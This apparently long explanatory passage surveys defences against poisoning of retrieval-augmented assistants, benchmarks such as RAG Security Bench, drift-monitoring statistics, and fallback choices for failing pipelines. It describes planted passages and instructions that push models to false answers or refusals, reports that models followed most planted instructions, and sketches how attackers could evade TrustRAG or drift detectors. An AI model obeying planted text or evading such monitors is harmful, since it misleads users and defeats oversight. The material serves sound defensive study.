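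The method relies on most groups containing no planted passage, so the centre of the majority should be close to the clean ones. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, and the condition for the guarantee no longer holds. Retrieving 12 passages would restore it, since 120 of the 220 groups would be clean even with two planted passages. Tan and colleagues' main tests used eight passages and a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages, which lies between the two cases.

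PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far an attacker can move the selected point, measured as an angle, but does not guarantee that the answer is correct. On Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) for Vicuna-7B. Two embeddings at a right angle have a cosine similarity of zero, so limits this large allow the passages' meaning to change almost completely.

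Tan and colleagues' system performed better in tests than its guarantee suggests. The table compares it with RobustRAG's keyword method and with no defence, under PoisonedRAG attacks.

| Model and questions | Measure | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Correct | 26% | 66% | 62% |
| | Attacker's answer | 46% | 9% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | Correct | 17% | 56% | 37% |
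| | Attacker's answer | 48% | 24% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | Correct | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| | Attacker's answer | 45% | 8% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | Correct | 23% | 31% | 49% |
| | Attacker's answer | 43% | 10% | 0% |

PRA-RAG nearly always prevented the attacker's answer, but it did not always give the correct one. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, 60% of its answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted. RobustRAG gave more correct answers than PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B but fewer with Vicuna-7B, so neither method is clearly more accurate.

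These defenses can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack, though the effect depends heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, Vicuna-7B answered 67% of questions correctly with ordinary RAG, 53% with PRA-RAG and 48% with RobustRAG. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 61%, 60% and 67%.

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues measured under 2 seconds for RobustRAG on short answers, so the absolute times depend on equipment and setup. A version of PRA-RAG that gives the model the selected texts instead of averaged embeddings protected less well. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against this version, compared with 1% against the embedding version, and accuracy was 47% compared with 62%.

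### RAG Security Bench

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own questions, models and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built RAG Security Bench to test 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks aim for a particular false answer. Three make the system refuse to answer a chosen question, and the other three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger word.

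The standard system retrieved five passages with Contriever and answered with GPT-4o-mini. For each category of attack, Zhang and colleagues used 100 questions that the system did not already answer as the attacker wanted. They tested 15 datasets, made up of five standard ones and two enlarged versions of each. The medium version adds five texts per question that support the correct answer, and the large version adds more.

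| Aim of the attack | Natural Questions | Medium version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular false answer | 51–97% | 4–50% | 0–20% |
| Refusal of a chosen question | 59–87% | 1–5% | 1–4% |
| Refusal after a trigger word | 0–99% | 0–5% | 0–3% |

The attacks succeeded far less often once the knowledge base contained many correct texts. In the original Natural Questions, the system usually retrieved only one correct text per question, so planted texts could easily fill the remaining places among the retrieved texts. In the larger versions, correct texts took most of those places. The strongest attack on the large version of Natural Questions was the CorruptRAG variant that rewrites its false claim as ordinary knowledge, which succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 44% on the large version of MS-MARCO.

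These figures are far below the roughly 80% that CorruptRAG reported with added correct knowledge. The difference is probably due to retrieval, since few of the planted texts reached the prompt on the large version of Natural Questions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching the knowledge base as a simple defence. But they added texts for the questions under attack, and an operator doesn't know which questions an attacker will choose. The operator must also keep the extra copies up to date. If the appliance maker stores its 30-day returns policy in 12 places and then shortens the period to 14 days, it must change all 12, or copies of the old policy may outnumber copies of the new one.

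The next table shows how the seven defences performed on the original Natural Questions. The first three columns of figures give attack success for black-box PoisonedRAG, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, and a planted instruction to give the false answer. The last column gives the share of correct answers under PoisonedRAG.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Instruction | Correct |
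|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 94% | 27% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes surprising text | 60% | 89% | 94% | 27% |
| Norm filter | Removes embeddings of unusual size | 61% | 89% | 94% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | The model explains which passages help | 57% | 62% | 41% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | The model compares passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 69% | 42% | 39% |
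| RobustRAG | Combines separate answers | 31% | 26% | 28% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters passages, then uses the model's own knowledge | 5% | 4% | 3% | 68% |

RobustRAG's certificate requires good passages to outnumber bad ones. Nearly all the passages retrieved under PoisonedRAG were planted, so the results here do not contradict the certificate. The defence still halved the attack's success rate, but fewer than half of the answers were correct.

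TrustRAG (a 2025 defence unrelated to the expert-voting system of the same name) did best by a wide margin, but Zhang and colleagues still judge its ability to counter poisoning to be limited. Tan and colleagues criticise defences of this kind for relying on what the model already knows. A language model has probably learned the answers to many Natural Questions from Wikipedia, but it does not know an appliance maker's returns policy, so it could not recognise a false one this way.

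One result also suggests how much the defences reduce accuracy when an attack fails. The benchmark's version of Phantom never got its planted text retrieved, and the undefended system answered 99% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 82% with TrustRAG and 84% with RobustRAG. RobustRAG refused to answer 14% of the questions, and the benchmark counted these refusals as successful attacks, although the defence probably caused them.

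The defences were more effective against attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer a chosen question. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG reduced the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 1% or less. Changing the language model helped less. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% to 76% of the questions across ten models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted planted instructions better than the others but still followed 65% of them. Attacks were less successful in longer conversations and against systems that search for documents only when they need to.

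### Why one attack scores both 62% and 97%

Zhang and colleagues measured 62% for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, compared with the 97% Zou and colleagues measured using PaLM 2. Zhang and colleagues think the difference in language model is the likely reason. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2.

The difference in models may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The attack success rate did not exceed 76% for any of the ten models in the benchmark, whereas the original attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.

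Retrieval doesn't seem to be the cause either. About 96% of the retrieved passages were planted in the original experiment, and the benchmark's retrieval score was also 0.96. The difference must arise mostly after the model receives the passages. Besides the model, the two experiments differed in their questions, false answers and method of judging success. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer. Zou and colleagues used a simpler method, but they checked it by hand, so it probably didn't inflate the original figure much. The questions and false answers are therefore a plausible remaining cause, since a model is presumably more likely to repeat a false claim when it can't answer the question correctly without retrieval.

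Other teams found even lower success rates for the same attack when planted passages were in the minority. Using Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, Xiang and colleagues measured 37% with one planted passage in ten, and Tan and colleagues measured 46% with a fifth of the passages planted. Neither 62% nor 97% is a general success rate for PoisonedRAG, and a defence that reduces one team's figure to 10% isn't necessarily better than one that reduces another's to 20%.

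### Where researchers have looked for defences

Xu and colleagues counted 135 studies, of which 64 are about attacks, 56 are about defences, and 15 evaluate existing methods. At the knowledge base, they found 42 papers on attacks but only four on defences. Of the other defence papers, 12 are about protecting retrieval, 21 are about defences that act after retrieval, and 19 are about controlling access or protecting confidential data.

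The contrast between 42 and 4 somewhat overstates the gap, because a defence can act at a later stage than the attack it stops. RobustRAG, for example, acts after retrieval but protects against texts planted before it. The proportions also depend on how the papers were selected. Xu and colleagues found 552 eligible papers, from which experts chose 132 and then added three. The counts show where researchers have worked but don't measure how well the methods protect a system.

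Attack and defence papers also differ in what they assume about the target. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 study attackers who want to affect many future questions or collect unknown documents. Only two of the 56 defence papers address such attackers, and both concern confidentiality. The other 54 study how to protect a fixed set of questions or documents. Good results on 100 test questions therefore don't show that a defence would detect a gradual shift in how the assistant describes one brand of blender.

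Few defences have been evaluated against an attacker who knows how they work. The exceptions that Xu and colleagues single out are RobustRAG, whose guarantee covers such an attacker by definition, and RAGShield, which missed 31% of the attempts designed to evade it. An attacker who studied TrustRAG could look for questions that the model cannot answer from its own knowledge and plant a single text, leaving no cluster to detect. No one has run that test, so TrustRAG's 5% describes only its performance against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

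## How can an operator notice that live inputs have changed?

A fraud scorer can misjudge 1,000 payments that all pass the checks on form and authenticity, because they no longer resemble the payments in its training data. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning a change in the statistical pattern of the data after a model is built. An operator can notice one by comparing recent data as a whole with older data. The comparison can also reveal some faulty feeds. For example, the switch from kilometres per hour to metres per second would cut the recorded average travel speed to less than a third of its previous value.

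### Shifts in inputs, outcomes and the link between them

Let $P(x, y)$ be the probability that a payment has features $x$ and outcome $y$, where the outcome is either fraudulent or honest. It splits into two factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. During an electronics sale, for example, customers make larger payments, but a payment of a given kind is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. After thieves steal card numbers, for example, the share of fraudulent payments may double, though each fraud looks like earlier ones. Many researchers use "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which can happen when thieves start buying different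 things.

Concept drift can occur while the inputs barely change, for example if thieves switch from buying electronics to buying gift cards while honest customers behave exactly as before.

| Per day | Electronics payments | Fraudulent | Gift card payments | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 5 |
| After | 9,955 | 5 | 10,045 | 50 |

The scorer learned that electronics payments are ten times as risky as gift card payments, and now the opposite is true. But the number of payments in each category has changed by less than half a percent, which is less than the random day-to-day variation. The total number of frauds is still 55. If the thieves' gift card payments look like everyone else's, no comparison of inputs will reveal the change, and the company will learn of it only when cardholders report the frauds, perhaps weeks later.

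### Four ways to compare old data with new

The population stability index (PSI) is the most common measure in industry. The operator sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of old values $p_j$ in each bin with the share of new values $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Suppose the operator chose four bins for payment amounts so that each held 25% of last year's payments. This month they hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The bins contribute 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071 to the population stability index (PSI), which comes to about 0.23. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change that requires action. Some teams instead set a single alarm at 0.2, so this month's payments would trigger an alarm at those companies but not at one that acts only above 0.25.

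The PSI misses any change inside a bin. It also breaks down when a bin is empty, because the logarithm is then undefined.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bins. For every possible value, it compares the shares of old and new data at or below that value, and takes the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the old payments and 30% of the new ones fall in the two lowest bins, so the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points.

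Both methods usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all payments are large and half happen at night. If all the large payments used to happen by day and now happen at night, neither feature's own distribution has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. A function $k$ measures how similar two payments are, and the test averages it over pairs:

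$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

If old and new payments follow the same pattern, an old payment is on average as similar to a new one as to another old one, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size, and a poorly chosen similarity function $k$ can hide a change.

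The operator can also train a classifier to tell old payments from new ones, then test it on payments it was not trained on. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. On 1,000 test payments, 51% correct could easily be luck, but 55% is strong evidence of a shift. The operator can then see what has changed by looking at the payments the classifier most confidently labels as new. This method needs more data than the other tests.

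### Why monitors raise false alarms

The customary PSI limits ignore the size of the sample. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that they have no statistical justification and describes a calibrated alternative that other researchers derived. With $n$ old and $m$ new values in $r$ bins, the quantity

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

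approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. For four bins, it exceeds 7.81 by chance only 5% of the time. In the payment example, with 50 payments from each period, it is 5.7, so the difference could be chance. With 100 from each period it is 11.4, and the shift is probably real.

This calibration has the opposite problem in large samples. With a million payments from each period, the test would raise an alarm if one bin grew from 25% to 25.2% and another shrank to 24.8%. The change would be real but almost certainly harmless, and it would still trigger the alarm because the test measures only how unlikely a difference is to arise by chance.

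Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. A company that tests 100 features a day at the 5% significance level should expect five false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the company would test each feature at the 0.05% level. This limits the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

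Ba instead uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the proportion of alarms that are false. It ranks the features by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed, and compares the $i$-th smallest with $i \times 0.05/100$. If ten of the 100 features each have a p-value of 0.4%, Bonferroni flags none of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the tenth is 0.5%, so that procedure flags all ten.

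In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on public census records with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

| Test | 50 records a day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, limit 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
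| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Singh sorted values into ten bins to calculate the PSI. With ten bins, random variation alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.18 in a batch of 50, according to Ba's formula. That is just below the limit, so constant alarms are unsurprising.

MMD's good record is misleading, because it detected almost nothing at its default settings when Singh shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the shift on up to 90% of days and the classifier on up to 46%. The study was small, used one dataset and changed one feature. Its detailed counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

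### How well the tests detect real changes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the best-known comparison of such tests, *Failing Loudly*. They altered two standard collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, then counted how often each method detected the change. The best method applied KS tests, with a Bonferroni correction, to the scores that an image classifier gave each possible class, rather than to the images themselves. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 images and 79% when given 10,000. A classifier trained to separate old images from new detected 21% and 67%.

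The method detected far fewer shifts when only some of the images had changed. Given 100 images, it detected 64% of shifts when the researchers had altered every image, but only 25% when they had altered one in ten.

A detected shift can be harmless. The tests detected a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits usually treated as one uniform dataset. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in a billion, but it did not harm the model that reads the digits. To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the examples that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on them.

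A later study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, instead of altered pictures, to examine a model that predicts death within two weeks. Testing the model's outputs again worked best, though with MMD instead of KS tests. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but comparing 14 days at a time showed one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. A long window can average out a short change, but a short window contains fewer patients and gives noisier results.

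The test also detected shifts at one hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, and the model then became worse at ranking patients with respiratory diseases by risk. The test detected no shift when two other hospitals upgraded a third blood test.

### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses complained that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

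*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to a change in the patients during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection could now come from the new virus, so the same input had a different meaning.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other hospital groups. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

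Part of this increase can be explained without any fault in the model. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the same 953 alerts would have come from 14% of patients. The cancellations do not explain the other 410 alerts a day, which could be false alarms or the result of more patients being in danger. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their data cannot distinguish between the two.

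The case shows that a monitor as simple as a daily count of alerts can be valuable. It requires no statistics on dozens of features and no knowledge of which patients had sepsis. The payment company could likewise track the share of payments it refuses. But staff at Michigan noticed the change because it gave them more work. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss patients, alerts would have fallen, and nurses would have had less reason to complain.

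### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

The best evidence of harm is a rise in errors, but calculating errors requires knowing the correct outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that methods based on input distributions avoid this requirement but may flag changes that do not affect performance. Several newer methods try to estimate accuracy from inputs and predictions alone.

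An operator can estimate current accuracy by reweighting old results to match the current mix of inputs. Suppose the fraud scorer was right about 99% of shop payments and 90% of online payments, and 80% of payments were in shops, so its overall accuracy was 97.2%. If online payments grow to half of the total, the estimate falls to 94.5%. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that $P(y \mid x)$ has not changed. When thieves moved from electronics to gift cards, this estimate would have stayed almost the same while the scorer missed most of the fraud.

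Another approach estimates performance from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 100 payments a 90% chance of being honest, and its probabilities are accurate, about 90 of them are honest. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that adjusts these confidence levels separately for each class before estimating performance. MOVAL is designed mainly for medical images from different scanners, and the paper presents its estimates as information for deployment decisions, not a guarantee of safety. If a model is confidently wrong about gift cards, the estimate of its performance will be too high.

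*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many estimated outcomes with a small number of true ones, which are used to correct the estimates. In a simple case, the estimated error rate for 100,000 payments might be 1%. Investigators then check 500 payments at random and find an error rate of 3%, although the estimate for those 500 was also 1%. The method adds the difference of two percentage points to the overall estimate and reports 3%. The paper finds that this gives more accurate and timely warnings than using either type of data alone.

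The payment company would have to choose the 500 carefully, because nobody can observe whether a refused payment would have led to a complaint. Investigators would have to contact the cardholder, or the company would have to let a few suspicious payments through to see whether anyone complains.

A monitor that has access to true outcomes can also try to identify the type of shift. *What Changed?* (2026) presents a detector that distinguishes changes in the inputs alone from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. On artificial data streams, it was the only detector tested that gave no false alarms, missed no changes and identified each type correctly. The changes in such streams are much cleaner than those in real payment data.

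### What to watch in a retrieval system

The operator of the appliance maker's support assistant can measure the questions, the retrieved passages and the answers, even though there are no columns of numbers to compare.

A change in users' questions may show that documents are missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) describes a detector that learns which region the knowledge base's embeddings occupy and flags questions that fall outside it. The paper uses the flags to decide when the assistant should decline to answer, but an operator could also count them. If the share of flagged questions rises from 2% to 10% in the week after the company launches a coffee machine, someone probably forgot to upload the manual.

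Average similarity scores between questions and passages would fall in the same situation, but they can also fall because of a technical change. If engineers update the embedding model but keep the old embeddings in the index, the retriever compares embeddings from two models that aren't directly comparable. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) proposes estimating how far the update has moved the questions' embeddings and moving them back, which avoids rebuilding the index. An operator can detect the problem by embedding the same 50 sentences every day and comparing the results with stored copies.

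The operator should investigate unusually high scores too, since they may come from planted texts that copy the question, as PoisonedRAG's do.

A change in the mix of sources can reveal a faulty update. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a legal assistant that cites decisions that no longer apply because a faulty pipeline refreshed its index with outdated case law. The paper recommends recording the index version and the time of each refresh, and raising an alert if, for instance, 80% of the retrieved text suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

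A large change in sources can be harmless. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, compared the documentation of ten software projects in October 2024 and October 2025. The share of relevant documents that came from the main project, LangChain, fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, because much of the material had moved to other projects. If an operator divided the documents into LangChain and everything else, the population stability index (PSI) would be about 0.30, well above the customary limit for action. But the later collection still contained the facts needed to answer 202 of 203 questions, as judged by a language model.

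Outdated passages are more dangerous than a change of source. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official knowledge had reversed in medicine, law, software and platform policies. They gave models the old document with questions the models could answer correctly without it. The outdated text changed 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, finds that retrieving only outdated passages is riskier than retrieving nothing relevant, because models without useful passages tend to express uncertainty.

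An operator can track the age of the passages behind each answer. Age is only a rough guide to whether a passage is still current, because a five-year-old returns policy may still be in force and one from last month may not be. A recorded expiry date is a clearer signal.

### Asking the same questions after every update

The most direct test is to ask the assistant a fixed set of questions before and after each change to the index and compare the individual answers, because average accuracy can stay nearly the same when many answers change. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) asked a system 400 Natural Questions with a small web index and again with a larger one that included all the documents of the first, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but in 800 comparisons, 46 answers changed from correct to incorrect and 34 from incorrect to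 correct. Another 155 changed from one incorrect answer to a different one, which does not affect accuracy.

A language model may also answer the same question differently when nothing has changed. Ning therefore asked every question twice with each index and calculated

$$\text{excess change} = \text{disagreement between indexes} - \text{disagreement within an index}$$

Answers differed in meaning 21.1% of the time when two runs used different indexes and 10.9% of the time when they used the same one, a difference of about 10.2 points. For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. When asked about Darth Vader's ship, for example, it switched from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*.

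The results varied with the questions, and only five of 200 answers changed in this consistent way on another collection, TriviaQA. The experiment also covered only one expansion of one index and models from a single family. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, since the larger index allowed the system to name an actor it could not identify before, so someone has to read the changed answers to judge whether they are worse.

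*Re:CAP* (2026) checks whether retrieval has missed relevant material and costs $0.59 to $2.05 per question at its default settings. Testing 1,000 questions a week would cost roughly $600 to $2,100. Using cheaper models cuts this cost by a factor of 4.6, with a small loss of accuracy.

Many of these tests use a language model as the judge. Its supplier may change it without notice, so a drop in scores could come from the judge instead of the assistant. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, records which judge produced each score and compares new scores with its own history. Its developers found that changing the format of the prompt or the response noticeably changed the judges' performance. To tell whether the judge or the assistant has changed, an operator can keep some old answers that human reviewers have scored and run the judge on them again.

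### Changes too slow or too small to raise an alarm

All these monitors work best when the data changes a lot or all at once, but an attacker can make small, gradual changes instead. Suppose the payment amounts move from 25% in each bin to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in equal daily steps over 30 days. An operator who compares each day with the day before will never see a PSI above 0.0004, but one who compares each day with a fixed month from last year would see a PSI above 0.10 after three weeks.

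A fixed reference becomes outdated as customers' habits change over a year, so the operator must renew it from time to time or accept constant alarms. If the new reference month includes the attacker's payments, the monitor will treat them as normal.

Fraud is also too rare to affect most totals. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, even a tenfold increase changes less than 1% of the inputs. The population stability index (PSI) would be only 0.09 even if the highest of four bins grew from 25% to 39% of all payments and the others shrank equally. A significance test on millions of payments could detect a change of less than 1%, but would also raise alarms about harmless changes of the same size.

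An attacker who knows how the monitor works can hide changes even better. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detection methods treat drift as independent of the deployed model, whereas an attacker studies the detection system first and tries to hide any trace. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that one can construct data streams that change without triggering commonly used detectors. Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer their tests as a defence against worst-case attacks.

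An attacker may need to change only one document in a retrieval system. Suppose the appliance maker's knowledge base has 50,000 passages, and a prankster adds one false post about returning refurbished blenders. Customers ask 10,000 questions a day, five of them about these returns, and the assistant retrieves five passages for each question. If the post is retrieved for all five, it makes up 0.002% of the knowledge base and 0.01% of the day's retrieved passages. The average age, similarity scores and mix of sources stay practically the same, but all five customers may receive a wrong answer.

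Random test questions are unlikely to help. If the company tests 200 questions drawn from ordinary traffic, there is about a 10% chance that any of them concerns refurbished blenders. And if the assistant's answers vary as much as those in Ning's experiment, about 22 of the 200 would differ from one run to the next anyway, so one more changed answer would not stand out.

The company can instead write a test question for every fact where a false answer would be harmful, such as the returns period for each type of product, and compare the answers with approved values after every update. It can also request a review whenever a new passage enters the top five results for one of these questions, even if the answer hasn't changed. This would catch the prankster's post about refurbished blenders, but only if one of the test questions covered them.

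## What should a system do when its data pipeline fails?

A fraud scorer still has to approve or refuse the next payment when its feature store stops responding. Its fallback is what it does when a component or data source is missing or untrustworthy. If engineers don't choose a fallback in advance, it will be whatever the code happens to do. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a faulty feature file triggered two fallbacks that nobody had deliberately chosen. The newer proxy crashed, and the older one gave every request a bot score of zero.

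### Six possible fallbacks

When its data pipeline fails, a system can refuse requests (fail closed), let them through (fail open), or continue with the last data known to be good (fail stale). It can also switch to a simpler model that needs fewer inputs, pass the decision to a person, or tell the user that it cannot answer.

| Fallback | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | A wrong approval does much more harm than a refusal | Anyone who can cause the failure can stop the service |
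| Fail open | Refusals cost more than the errors that get through | Anyone who can cause the failure avoids the check |
| Fail stale | The data changes slowly | Old values hide recent events |
| Simpler model | The remaining inputs are still informative | The simpler model may be easier to fool |
| Human decision | The cases are few and valuable | Staff cannot keep up with the volume |
| Plain refusal | The user can get the answer elsewhere | An attacker may want the refusal |

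A system that keeps using old data after its pipeline fails needs a limit on the data's age, and the right limit depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. If the feature store stops updating at 14:00, its count of a card's payments in the past hour still covers 40 of the right 60 minutes at 14:20, but none of them at 15:00. The card's average payment over the past month will hardly change in a day. The company might therefore use the count for up to ten minutes after the failure and the average for up to two days.

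A system may need different fallbacks for different kinds of data. If the support assistant cannot reach the help-desk software, it can safely quote yesterday's copy of the returns policy. But it should not rely on yesterday's list of who may read staff notes, because the company may have dismissed one of those people this morning. It should fail closed, denying access to the notes until it can check current permissions.

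Human review works only for a small share of cases. If a reviewer can check 20 payments an hour, a company with 10,000 payments an hour would need 500 reviewers to replace the scorer. With five reviewers, it could check the 100 largest each hour.

### Choosing a fallback for the fraud scorer

Suppose an approved fraud costs the payment company $200 and a wrongly refused sale costs it $8. If a share $p$ of payments is fraudulent, failing open costs $200p$ per payment on average and failing closed costs $8(1-p)$. Failing open is cheaper when

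$$200p < 8(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{8}{208} \approx 3.8\%$$

In a normal hour, 10 of the company's 10,000 payments are fraudulent. If the feature store fails by accident, approving every payment for an hour costs $2,000, while refusing every payment costs about $80,000, so the company should fail open.

Suppose a group of thieves can cause the outage, for example by flooding the feature store with requests. They save up 500 stolen cards and use them all during that hour. Frauds now make up 4.9% of payments, and approving everything costs $102,000. That is more than refusing everything would cost, so approving everything is no longer the right rule, as it was when the outage was accidental.

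A simpler model might do better in both cases. Suppose it uses only the details in the payment request, catches half of all fraud and wrongly refuses 1% of honest payments.

| Fallback for one hour | Accident (10 frauds) | Attack (510 frauds) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | $2,000 | $102,000 |
| Refuse everything | $79,920 | $79,920 |
| Use the simpler model | $1,799 | $51,799 |

But thieves who planned the outage might also have studied the simpler model. They choose the amount and other details of each payment, the only inputs the model has left. If the model catches only 20% of their attempts but still half of the ordinary fraud, the attack costs about $81,800, and refusing everything is again slightly cheaper.

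The company could also decide by payment amount. If a fraud costs the full payment $A$ and a refused sale still costs $8, approval is cheaper when the probability of fraud $p$ is below $8/(8+A)$. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent at every amount, the company should approve anything below about $8,000. If 5% are fraudulent, the limit falls to $152.

The company can't measure what share of payments are fraudulent during the outage, because cardholders may take weeks to report fraud. It can watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in attempted payments from cards it has rarely seen. It can also limit its losses by failing open for only ten minutes and then switching to a stricter rule. If the thieves spread their payments evenly over the hour, this would keep fraud losses to about $17,000. But an accidental outage longer than ten minutes would then cost more than if the company had continued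 to fail open.

### Timeouts and circuit breakers

A slow dependency can do more damage than one that has stopped. Suppose a payment company scores 1,000 payments a second, and each feature lookup normally takes 10 milliseconds. About 10 payments are then waiting at any moment. If lookups slow to five seconds, 5,000 payments will be waiting, and the scoring system may run out of memory and crash even though nothing is wrong with its own code.

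A timeout prevents this by limiting how long the scorer waits before it uses the fallback. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, at most about 50 payments wait at once. A shorter limit would free the scorer sooner but send more payments to the fallback on ordinary days, when a few lookups are slow for harmless reasons.

Software often repeats a failed request, which can make an overload worse. If the scorer tries each failed lookup three more times, an overloaded feature store receives up to four times as many requests. A circuit breaker stops the requests instead. After half of the last 100 lookups have failed, it might send every payment straight to the fallback for 30 seconds. It then allows a few test lookups and returns to normal if they succeed.

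An attacker may be able to trigger the circuit breaker on purpose. If payments from one dishonest merchant cause very slow lookups, a single breaker for the whole company would let that merchant switch off the full fraud check for everyone. Separate breakers for each merchant would limit the effect to that merchant's payments, but the company would have more software to maintain.

### Cloudflare's redesign

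Cloudflare had a second large outage on 5 December 2025, when an urgent security change triggered a different bug. For about 25 minutes, it failed to deliver traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had finished a redesign to prevent both kinds of failure. It found that both outages involved code that assumed its inputs would always be valid, and that both spread because a configuration change could reach most of the network within seconds.

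Cloudflare now releases most such changes gradually. A system called Snapstone packages each change, sends it out in stages while monitoring the network's health, and automatically restores the previous version if something goes wrong. The company already released its software this way, starting with its employees' traffic and then moving to its free customers, but data files like the one that failed in November had bypassed those stages.

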